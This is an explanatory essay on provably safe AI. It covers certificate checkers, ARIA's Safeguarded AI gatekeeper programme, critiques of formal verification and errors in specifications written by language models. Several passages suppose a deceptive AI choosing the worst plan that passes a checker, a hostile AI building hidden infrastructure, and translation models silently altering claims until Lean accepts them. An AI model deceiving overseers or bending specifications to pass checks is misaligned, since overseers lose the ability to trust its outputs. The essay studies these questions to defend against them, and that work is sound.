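V(5) = 1/243 ≈ 0.004.

The middle line shows that tomorrow's average score equals today's score when the chance of a fall is exactly ¼. If a fall is less likely, the average goes down, so ¼ is the worst case. If we freeze the score at 1 once the hospital runs out, the average score on day 30 is therefore at most 0.004. The score is 1 in every future where the hospital runs out and never negative in the others, so the chance of running out is also at most 0.004, or 0.4%. This is below the limit, so the plan goes ahead.

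Mathematicians call a function like V a supermartingale. As with a solver's certificate, finding one can take a long search, but the AI does the searching, and the checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro (*Provably safe systems*, 2023) point out that a checker for MetaMath, a proof language that can express all of mainstream mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.

An AI might try to make the plan look safer by submitting V(s) = 10⁻ˢ, which would put the risk at 0.001%. But tomorrow's average score could then be ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 0.1 = 2.575 times today's, so the checker would reject the certificate. The test does not depend on how the AI found its plan or what it was trying to achieve, so the hospital can use an AI that nobody understands or trusts, as long as the AI cannot alter the checker, the world model or the specification.

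People have to understand the world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this is often easier than understanding the AI. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can describe a strong player's method that briefly. Dalrymple and colleagues add that whether the world model is easier to understand will vary between fields, and that only experience will show where it is.

The certificate doesn't cover harms that the specification leaves out. A plan that takes crates from another hospital that needs them more still passes, and a deceptive AI could pick the worst of all the plans that pass. The guarantee also depends on the stock falling on at most one day in four, on average. Staff can watch for signs that this assumption is wrong. For example, if the stock fell on six of the first eight days, they should suspect the model, because under the model the chance of this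 is less than 1 in 200. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring of this kind, with a trustworthy backup that can take over. Simply switching the AI off may not be safe, for instance if it is driving a car.

### The claim that there is no other way

In their earlier paper, Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

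Their argument assumes an adversary that may be much more intelligent than people. It uses Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AGI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it. People might have other evidence that a system is safe, but a clever adversary could manufacture evidence or manipulate beliefs, whereas it could not prove a false theorem.

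The inference is sound for a fully specified finite machine, because someone could in principle check every state it can reach. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶, and the shortest proof of a true property could be too long for anyone to find or store. A system that engineers have failed to prove safe may therefore still have no flaw for an adversary to find. The argument is still a good reason to prefer systems with proofs.

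Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the proofs must also cover the machines on which AI runs. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. With this method, a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would make this check compulsory with what they call provably compliant hardware. A graphics processor of this kind would not run any program without a valid proof, so stealing or copying a dangerous AI would be useless.

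Other devices would follow "provable contracts", rules that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design a virus and drones to release it. The design program would have to prove that its output was safe, the processors would have to certify the program, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof before operating. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the processors that run AGI and the factories that make those processors.

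This plan needs hardware that can withstand any physical attack, or at least detect one and erase its own secret keys. It also needs every maker of powerful hardware to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro list the formal theory of such hardware, and of sensors that nobody can fool, among the unsolved problems.

### Turning learned skills into programs

They do not expect the AGI in this plan to be a neural network, because they consider large networks too messy to verify. In their view, networks are powerful because they learn well, which is an advantage only during training. Training uses gradients to find how to improve a network at each step, but a search through all possible programs has no such guide. Once a network has learned a good method, an ordinary program could carry it out just as fast, and engineers could verify that program.

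There are two ways to get that program. An AI could write down what it knows as code, much as a physicist turns an intuition for how objects fall into equations. Or a second AI could work out the algorithm that the first one's weights implement, which would mean automating a field called mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the first way might require an AI that is already AGI, which could be too late.

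Bollig's two small networks illustrate the second way. One always returns the larger of its two inputs and can be rewritten as a one-line program, max(x₁, x₂). The other only approximates this function, and a program that copied it exactly would be no clearer than its weights. Replacing it with max(x₁, x₂) would be an improvement, but only because we already know what the network was supposed to compute. For a skill such as translation, nobody has an independent definition of the right answer, so it is hard to say which parts of the network's behaviour the program should keep.

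Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, do not require this step. They allow the AI to remain a black box as long as a verifier approves what it does. They also describe their programme as part of a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability, and accept that there may be other ways to get a quantitative guarantee.

### ARIA's programme

While the framework was taking shape, David Dalrymple was setting up a programme to build it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. According to Innovate UK KTN's notice for applicants, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper would provide guarantees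 like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

ARIA divided the work into theory and tools, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, one of Vehicle's developers, and Robert Atkey lead one on a logic for verified machine learning, and Mirco Giacobbe leads another on supermartingale certificates. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single organisation to develop the machine learning. Nine teams received funding in April 2025 to work towards applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

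ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million were due, and put the money into the tools instead. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the gatekeeper needed, and that he would probably not have selected any of the applicants.

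A second change affected the applications. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with much less risk than through a general chat service. This depended on the most dangerous models not becoming openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved that assumption. It dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, but let the nine existing teams finish their work. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA now wants the programme to make society more resilient to AI, and no longer expects it to settle how companies deploy AI.

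Ammann describes tools that would still serve the original idea: a common language for models that mix continuous motion, chance, software and neural networks, and a database that accepts a theorem only after checking its proof. Many AI agents could work on the same model at once, while people focused on reviewing its assumptions and specifications. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases.

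### What ARIA has demonstrated

As of autumn 2026, ARIA had not publicly reported a finished demonstration of the programme's full scheme, in which an AI proposes a plan for a real system, a checker verifies the plan against a model of that system, and someone carries it out under a stated limit on risk. There is therefore no model size or failure probability to quote, though individual teams may have results that ARIA has not publicised.

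The closest example is SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA gives no specification, certificate or bound for any of these products.

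Most of the new money for applications is going into software and hardware security. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade systems secure. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, requires teams to work in eight-week cycles while a separate group attacks what they build. Each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

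Ammann cites HACMS as a precedent for this kind of work. In that American military research programme, verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. But security proofs need much less of a world model. For the verified firewall that Dalrymple hoped would show the tools' value, the model mainly has to describe what an attacker can send and do. It need not predict how patients, markets or the weather will respond. A successful firewall would show that AI can make proofs cheap enough for important software, but it would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital or an electricity grid well enough to trust an AI's plans for it.

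Tegmark's foundation has made a similar choice. Its main project, described in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), is to verify the code of the messaging app Signal. One example is a function that does arithmetic on very large numbers, each stored in five pieces. The theorem states that the function's output equals its input modulo a fixed number p, and that each piece stays within its limits. AI agents can write the proofs and Lean checks them, but people still write the specifications.

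## The view that proof cannot carry the main weight of AI safety

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that formal verification can be the main reason for believing a powerful AI is safe, because the harms people fear depend on biology, machinery and human behaviour that nobody can describe completely. These critics mostly like formal verification, and some work on closely related tools. They think proofs are most useful for ordinary software, which ARIA and Tegmark's foundation now put much of their effort into verifying. Parts of the critics' case go back to a dispute about software that began in the 1970s.

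### The dispute over program verification

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof alone does not make people believe a theorem. Mathematicians come to believe it because others read the proof, find its mistakes, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere. The three thought that proofs about programs would never receive this scrutiny. An earlier version of their paper concludes that program verification is "bound to fail", as quoted in *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software.

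They also pointed out that people keep changing real programs, and that verifying a changed program may be as hard as verifying the original. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) supports this with figures for the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, they needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again.

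The prediction of failure was still wrong. The seL4 team finished its proof, and Xavier Leroy verified an optimising C compiler, CompCert. According to *QED at Large*, his work increased people's confidence in both the compiler and the programs they compile with it. Since Isabelle checks the 165,000 lines of the seL4 proof, reviewers can concentrate on the theorem's statement and on Isabelle itself.

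Omohundro, who says the 1979 paper set computer science back by decades, thinks formal proofs are a better way to convince other people to trust a design, because anyone can run a proof checker. An engineer's private reasons for trusting a design convince only people with a similar background, and a manager has to rely on the engineer's reputation.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. He argued that a proof concerns a program as an abstract object, while a running program is a physical process. A proof can establish what a machine will do if its circuits behave as assumed. Only observation can support that assumption, so no proof can settle what the machine will actually do.

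Defenders of verification can accept that proofs rest on assumptions that need evidence, and still want the proofs. Suppose someone proves that a program never reveals a secret key, provided that the computer follows its manual. Tests showing that the computer does so then support every program with a proof of this kind. But the assumption can fail. On some memory chips, repeatedly accessing certain cells flips bits in neighbouring cells, an effect called Rowhammer that attackers can use to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro would add the chip's physics to the model and prove that software never produces a dangerous pattern of access. That guarantee would be stronger, but it would require evidence that the model of the chip is accurate.

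### Missing models of the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar objection about the world outside the computer. He lists five limitations and applies them to threats that Tegmark, Omohundro and the developers of guaranteed safe AI hope to prevent, such as engineered viruses and misinformation.

He first argues that proofs apply to symbols, so people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's physical behaviour over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it.

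Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. She also argues that guarantees over short periods can be enough if a simpler backup controller can always bring the system back to safety, because the AI then needs approval only for its next few steps.

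Omohundro replies that engineers already build bridges that last for centuries, using rules whose limits they know. Another commenter objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepts that current engineering rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, so he wants proofs that cover every action available to a defined class of adversaries.

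Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could collect the data needed to initialize such a model. He thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A team at Google took years to scan one-millionth of a human brain, and the scan filled 1.4 petabytes of data.

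Some properties of a physical system can also be proved without simulating it. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring, whose energy ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant. Here m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. Suppose m is 1 kg and k is 4 N/m, and we know only that the weight starts within 0.3 metres of the resting point, at no more than 0.8 m/s. Its energy is then at most 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5 joules. Since ½ × 4 × x² cannot exceed 0.5, the weight never moves more than 0.5 metres from the resting point. The proof doesn't require the exact starting position or speed, but it does require a conserved quantity or something similar, and another commenter doubted that anyone would find one for a brain or a large neural network.

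Ammann proposes a shortcut of this kind for viruses. Scientists would check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus could not infect people. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and she admits the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The scheme would not cover another of Dickson's cases, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell.

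Omohundro's simpler answer is that a biosafety board would approve DNA sequences, and the synthesiser would refuse any without the board's digital signature. He says that he and Tegmark never wanted a machine to work out which DNA is safe. Proving that the synthesiser rejects unsigned sequences is much easier, because the biology is left to the board. But Tegmark and Omohundro's paper does require the program that designs a molecule to prove that its output is safe for humans, so Dickson did not invent the more ambitious version.

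Dickson seems to be right about misinformation. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where a user will post an answer. Ammann accepts that language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and does not recommend her approach for chatbots.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until it is too late. Experts have already spent something like millions of hours on each of the modelling problems he describes. An AI at the level of a human expert would only add to those hours, so he thinks a breakthrough would take superintelligence, which is what people want to be protected from. Ammann replies that much weaker systems could draft parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, while people check the result. Neither had much evidence about this when they wrote.

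Last, Dickson argues that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a user who reaches a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. He concludes that such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspections. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system. She agrees that people must then be able to trust the hardware, so her proposal depends on tamper-resistant devices, which Tegmark and Omohundro list among their unsolved problems.

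### Moving the problem around

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for testing software. He attended the workshop that drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper, but does not believe the paper's central claims. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model and a specification has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

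Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down where others can examine them. Threat modelling can do that too, but a formal model also lets a machine check cases that nobody thought of. Building one seems worth the effort for a power grid, where engineers already have good equations. For a threat that depends on how people react to an argument, the formal model would be so crude that Hatfield-Dodds's alternative looks better.

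He also criticises proposals to build verified software tools instead of generally capable AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best. Tools are also easy to turn into agents, because a user can ask a tool which action to take next, send the answer to a robot, and repeat.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, offers a possible answer to the first point. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of the networks' knowledge as verified code. If so, verified software might keep up.

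Omohundro largely accepts the second point. He thinks even models small enough for a phone may soon be able to cause harm, so he wants to secure the computers, laboratories and machines they could attack. When one commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous.

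### The old thesis applied to machine-written proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, respond by renewing the argument they made with Perlis. They write about mathematics, but they think the same faults ruined program verification in the 1980s. They group their objections under specification, regress and utility.

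DeMillo and Lipton use Euler's formula as an example of a faulty specification. The formula says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities but had no definition that excluded the others. For a picture frame, the total is 0. For a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took about another hundred years to settle which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton warn that an AI could make a similar mistake in its definitions and then produce a flawless proof of the wrong claim.

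Supporters of formal proof agree that this can happen, which is one reason to have people write or review the specifications. People would then apply the scrutiny that DeMillo and Lipton value to the statement of a theorem, which is usually much shorter than the proof. This only works if the statement is short enough to review, but DeMillo and Lipton expect specifications for hard problems to be large and delicate pieces of software themselves.

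DeMillo and Lipton raise the problem of regress, or who checks the checker. They argue that a reader must trust the language model that found the proof, the Lean kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. The reader does not need to trust the language model, because the kernel checks whatever it produces, but does need to trust the kernel, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. An independent checker also missed that error. DeMillo and Lipton attribute this to a blind spot it shared with the kernel, but the checker had a different bug.

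They also point out that any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single false result in a shared library could let people "prove" anything, and the damage would grow as more proofs came to depend on that library. The best reply is that machine-checked proofs are easy to recheck. After fixing a bug in a kernel, developers can rerun every old proof to find those that relied on it, which is much harder with proofs that only human referees have read.

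The argument about utility is that even a correct proof has little value if nobody can learn from it, because mathematicians want ideas they can use elsewhere. This matters less for safety, because passengers need a car's braking rule to work whether or not its proof is instructive. But engineers do need to know which assumptions the proof relies on, or they may change the car in a way that breaks one. DeMillo and Lipton do not want to ban machine-checked proofs, which they compare to long, boring calculations.

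### Verbal and real disagreements

Some of the dispute is over what "guarantee" means. Dickson takes it to mean a failure rate of zero, or very close to it. Ammann also uses it for a proof that a risk is at most, say, 1%. Such a limit is more useful when there is no adversary. The 1% limit made sense for the hospital's stock of medicine because nobody was trying to make it run out. In Dickson's example of a DNA synthesiser, an attacker would keep looking for a request that gets through, and one success could be a catastrophe.

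Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring an AI would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that the world model is correct, and monitoring is meant to catch errors in that model. Ammann and Omohundro agree with his objection that the weights of large models are far too complex to verify, and they propose checking the AI's outputs instead.

Both sides also support proofs of ordinary software. Dickson wants engineers to keep developing tools like the one used for Perseverance, especially as AI systems start to run power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Better software security would help with safety, for example by making it harder for a hostile state to steal a powerful model from the company that built it.

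The main disagreement is about how far the method extends. Hatfield-Dodds complains, in a comment under Ammann's reply, that its advocates limit it to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but say that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, such as power grids and supply chains, could add up to broad protection. Hatfield-Dodds finds it laughable to claim that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative enough to be useful. He calls the whole programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. The framework was less than a year old when he wrote, and a commenter thought the charge unfair. The charge is harder to dismiss now, since ARIA has still not reported a demonstration of the full scheme.

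### Four questions that divide them

The property people want to prove can be hard to write down. A programmer can specify that two motors never run in opposite directions, but it is much harder to specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because the program's requests may look normal. Omohundro would prove the server secure instead, which at least gives its owner a definite property to write down. Even simple physical properties can be hard to specify. When commenters discussed a challenge to build a provably secure lock, they first had to ask what counts as picking it. One asked about a robot arm that takes the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket.

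A proof about a model may not hold for the running system. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. One commenter argued that engineers could not have proved this impossible with a model at any level of detail, because a model based on fundamental physics would be unusable and a circuit diagram leaves out power supply failures. Omohundro replied that engineers can still prove limits on the probability of a failure and on the damage it causes. This requires a model that is simple enough to use and still includes the failures that matter.

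No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro responds that engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can choose designs they know how to verify. For example, if nobody can predict how long a search will take, the program can stop it after a fixed time and switch to a fallback, which puts a provable limit on the program's running time. Sceptics doubt that systems built under such restrictions could compete with general AI.

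Donaldson spent years on formal methods before moving to randomised testing, largely because he could not make proofs work for large systems. He now thinks AI may remove that obstacle, and reports that the best models of late 2025 were much better at writing formal proofs than earlier ones. Easier proofs would weaken the 1979 argument about the effort of verifying programs that keep changing. They would not address the doubt raised by Dickson, who expected AI to get better at proofs but doubted that it would improve in the same way at world models and specifications.

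## Can the wanted property be written down?

People who argue about this question often have different properties in mind. An engineer verifying a braking rule is thinking of a distance in metres, while someone worried about chatbots is thinking of honesty. Some properties have an exact formula, others have only a proxy (a formula for something related), and a few have no accepted formula.

"Stay at least 2 metres from the wall" can be written exactly as G(d ≥ 2), where d is the measured distance and G again means "at every step". "Never call the delete function" can be written as G ¬call(delete). Once two engineers agree on how to measure d, they cannot disagree about whether a given run satisfies the first formula, though they may still have forgotten to specify other requirements.

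An engineer can specify a proxy for fairness in lending by requiring the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in gender. A network that doesn't take gender as an input meets this requirement, even if it rejects applicants for career breaks that mostly women take.

Honesty has no accepted formula. Roughly, an honest speaker asserts only what they believe, so the formula would need one function that maps a sentence to the claim it makes and another that reads a model's beliefs off its internal values. Researchers can train a second network to guess those beliefs, but a proof would then be about the guesses. Harmlessness is no easier to define, because the same paragraph about a poison can help a nurse or a murderer. A developer could write an exact rule that forbids every text on a fixed list, but the rule would still allow paraphrases.

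### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness, the subject of most network verification, is also a proxy. A network that answers "cat" to every image never changes its answer, so it is robust around every input for every distance ε. Researchers avoid rewarding such networks by counting only correctly classified images. The robustness formula doesn't define what a cat is, so the correct answers come from people who labelled the images.

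The proof also covers nothing outside the region. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's answer for a photograph of a zebra crossing stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 8 steps out of 255. If the camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, a point on the edge of a stripe can go from white to black, a change of about 255 steps. Fog or a different crossing would change the image even more.

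A robustness region can be too large. If colour values run from 0 to 1, every image differs from a uniformly grey one by at most ½ in each value. With ε = ½, no classifier can be robust at both a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, because the grey image lies in both regions and would have to be classified as both. Somebody therefore has to judge which changes are too small to matter, since no formula determines this.

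### The circularity in perception

What a carmaker wants from a pedestrian detector N is closer to

∀x, Ped(x) ⇒ N(x) = "pedestrian",

where x is an image and Ped(x) means that x shows a pedestrian. Defining Ped in terms of pixels runs into the problem that Bollig raised about dogs. Anyone who could run the definition on an image would already have a perfect detector, and would need N only if N were faster.

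A specification can be much simpler than the programs that satisfy it. For example, defining a sorted list takes one line, while sorting a list quickly takes more. But nobody has found a simple description of pedestrians in terms of pixels, even one that would be slow to compute.

Engineers can avoid this circularity, but only by taking on a different difficulty. They could write a program that draws street scenes from a list of numbers, such as each person's position and height, and prove that N finds the person in every drawing. This requires no definition of Ped, but it doesn't show how closely the drawings resemble real photographs. They could also use another network in place of Ped, which "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" allows for human concepts. The theorem would then establish that the two networks agree, including where both are wrong.

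Engineers could also assume the detector's accuracy. They would prove that the car stops in time as long as N never misses a pedestrian in more than, say, three frames in a row, and then estimate from road tests how often it misses more than that. This seems the best of the three options for now, because testers can measure the unproved part.

### Regions and word lists

For text, researchers have to choose what counts as a small change. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers, so researchers can define a region around each vector as they would around an image. Network verifiers can work with these regions directly. However, almost no point in such a region corresponds to an actual word, and words with nearby vectors do not reliably have similar meanings. "Good" and "bad" often have similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences.

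Another way to specify the property is to list the permitted substitutions for each word. People can read the list and object to it, which they cannot do with a region of vector space. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four substitutes, the sentence has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion, which is too many for a verifier to try. The verifier can instead bound the network's output over boxes that contain the vectors of all the permitted words, but these boxes also contain many points that are not words. Even a good list does not cover an added "not" or a change of word order.

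The 2026 bounds for GPT-2, which rely partly on a safety multiplier, cover regions in the model's numerical encoding. The safeNLP benchmark combines regions with listed rewordings by drawing each box around a sentence and its paraphrases. Verifiers proved the property for fewer than half of those boxes, even though the filters they checked are tiny.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Mistakes also happen when an exact formula exists. Suppose an engineer wants a function that sorts whole numbers and specifies that "the output is sorted". The following Lean code satisfies that specification:

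```lean
def alwaysEmpty (_ : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem alwaysEmpty_sorted (xs : List Int) :
    (alwaysEmpty xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem states that every element of the output is at most as large as every later one, and the proof is a library fact that this holds for the empty list. Lean is right to accept it. The engineer forgot to say that the output must rearrange the input:

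```lean
def Sorts (f : List Int → List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

Perm means that two lists contain the same elements, each the same number of times. alwaysEmpty returns an empty list for the input [1], so it no longer passes. If the engineer had required the same elements but not the same counts, a function that turned [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would have passed.

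For whole numbers, the corrected specification allows exactly one output for each input, but it does not limit how long the function may take. A function that tried every ordering would satisfy it, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

A specification can also be too strong. If we write < in place of ≤ in the sorting specification, no function can satisfy it, because an input such as [2, 2] has no strictly increasing rearrangement. Every attempted proof then fails, which makes this mistake easier to notice than a specification that is too weak, where the proof succeeds.

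### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write many specifications, and they make the same kinds of mistake. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. The conclusion should be

∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x),

with the condition that K is not empty. One faulty version omits this condition and is false. Another swaps the quantifiers to ∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K, which is true of any function at all, since x can be y itself. Lean accepts all three as well-formed. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the statements that a leading translation system produced had drifted from the original meaning.

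*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful measurements of how faithfully models translate mathematical statements into Lean. Models translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and a translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models each graded it at least 9 out of 10. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but faithful ones for only 57.7%. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but didn't count as faithful, and a majority confirmed 54 of them as errors.

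One of the 54 concerned a set of matrices closed under products and inverses, which has to contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the translated conditions but does not contain the identity. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so people miss such details too.

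Access to error messages raised the share of the agent's statements that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were translations that failed the test of meaning. An agent can often get rid of an error message by changing the claim. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that helps students with proofs, reports that this happened when students made small mistakes, such as leaving out a matrix transpose. The Lean version would not compile until the system had corrected the mistake, so the system checked a step that the student had not written. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones.

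A translation can also make a false claim provable. *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with thousands of reasoning steps that its developers altered to make them wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) quotes one such step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 45. One model specialised for translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a theorem. All the specialised models tested often silently corrected errors in this way, and general-purpose models did so much less.

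Newer models do far better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a single attempt at each statement, without tools. Their translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, the judge, accepted 83.3% for each model, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found real errors in only 4, so most of the remaining gap seems to come from the judge rejecting correct translations. These results call for caution because Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may have seen the public textbooks in training.

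Results for software are harder to compare because researchers judge them differently. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 581 problems from programming contests. For each problem, a model had to write one condition for valid inputs and another for correct outputs, and both had to give the right result on every hidden test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Newer models have since overtaken these. GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it could not specify, writing a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was wrong.

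*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined programs with machine-written specifications and proofs. Of the programs that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% had a specification that was also nontrivial, gave the right verdict on test cases, and provably matched a reference specification. The true share of good specifications may be higher, because two specifications can match even when an attempt to prove it fails. But some of the errors are as basic as the sorting one. One function was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection, but its specification required only that the result have the right length. For a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9], which is not in the collection.

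A model that reads the code before writing the specification can copy the code's bugs into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models by giving them faulty C programs along with the requirements. Only about a quarter of the programs received a well-formed specification that matched the requirements. When a verifier wrongly approved a faulty program, it was usually because the model had adapted the specification to the fault.

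### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

All of these errors are in statements. The study led by Anders Hansen, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), concerns the argument that leads to the statement. It found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof do not correspond, and it describes two mismatches in detail. One involves an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction. According to OpenAI's paper, m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control the first m derivatives of the solution φ. The Lean proof uses m + 5, so it establishes a weaker result and leaves the paper's stronger one unchecked. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version of the bound contains an additional quantity and is proved differently.

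They attribute this to how models produce such proofs. A model starts with a Lean statement of the theorem and a proof in ordinary language, then revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this process checks whether the Lean proof still follows the original argument. As an example, they asked ChatGPT to translate a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of translating the original argument.

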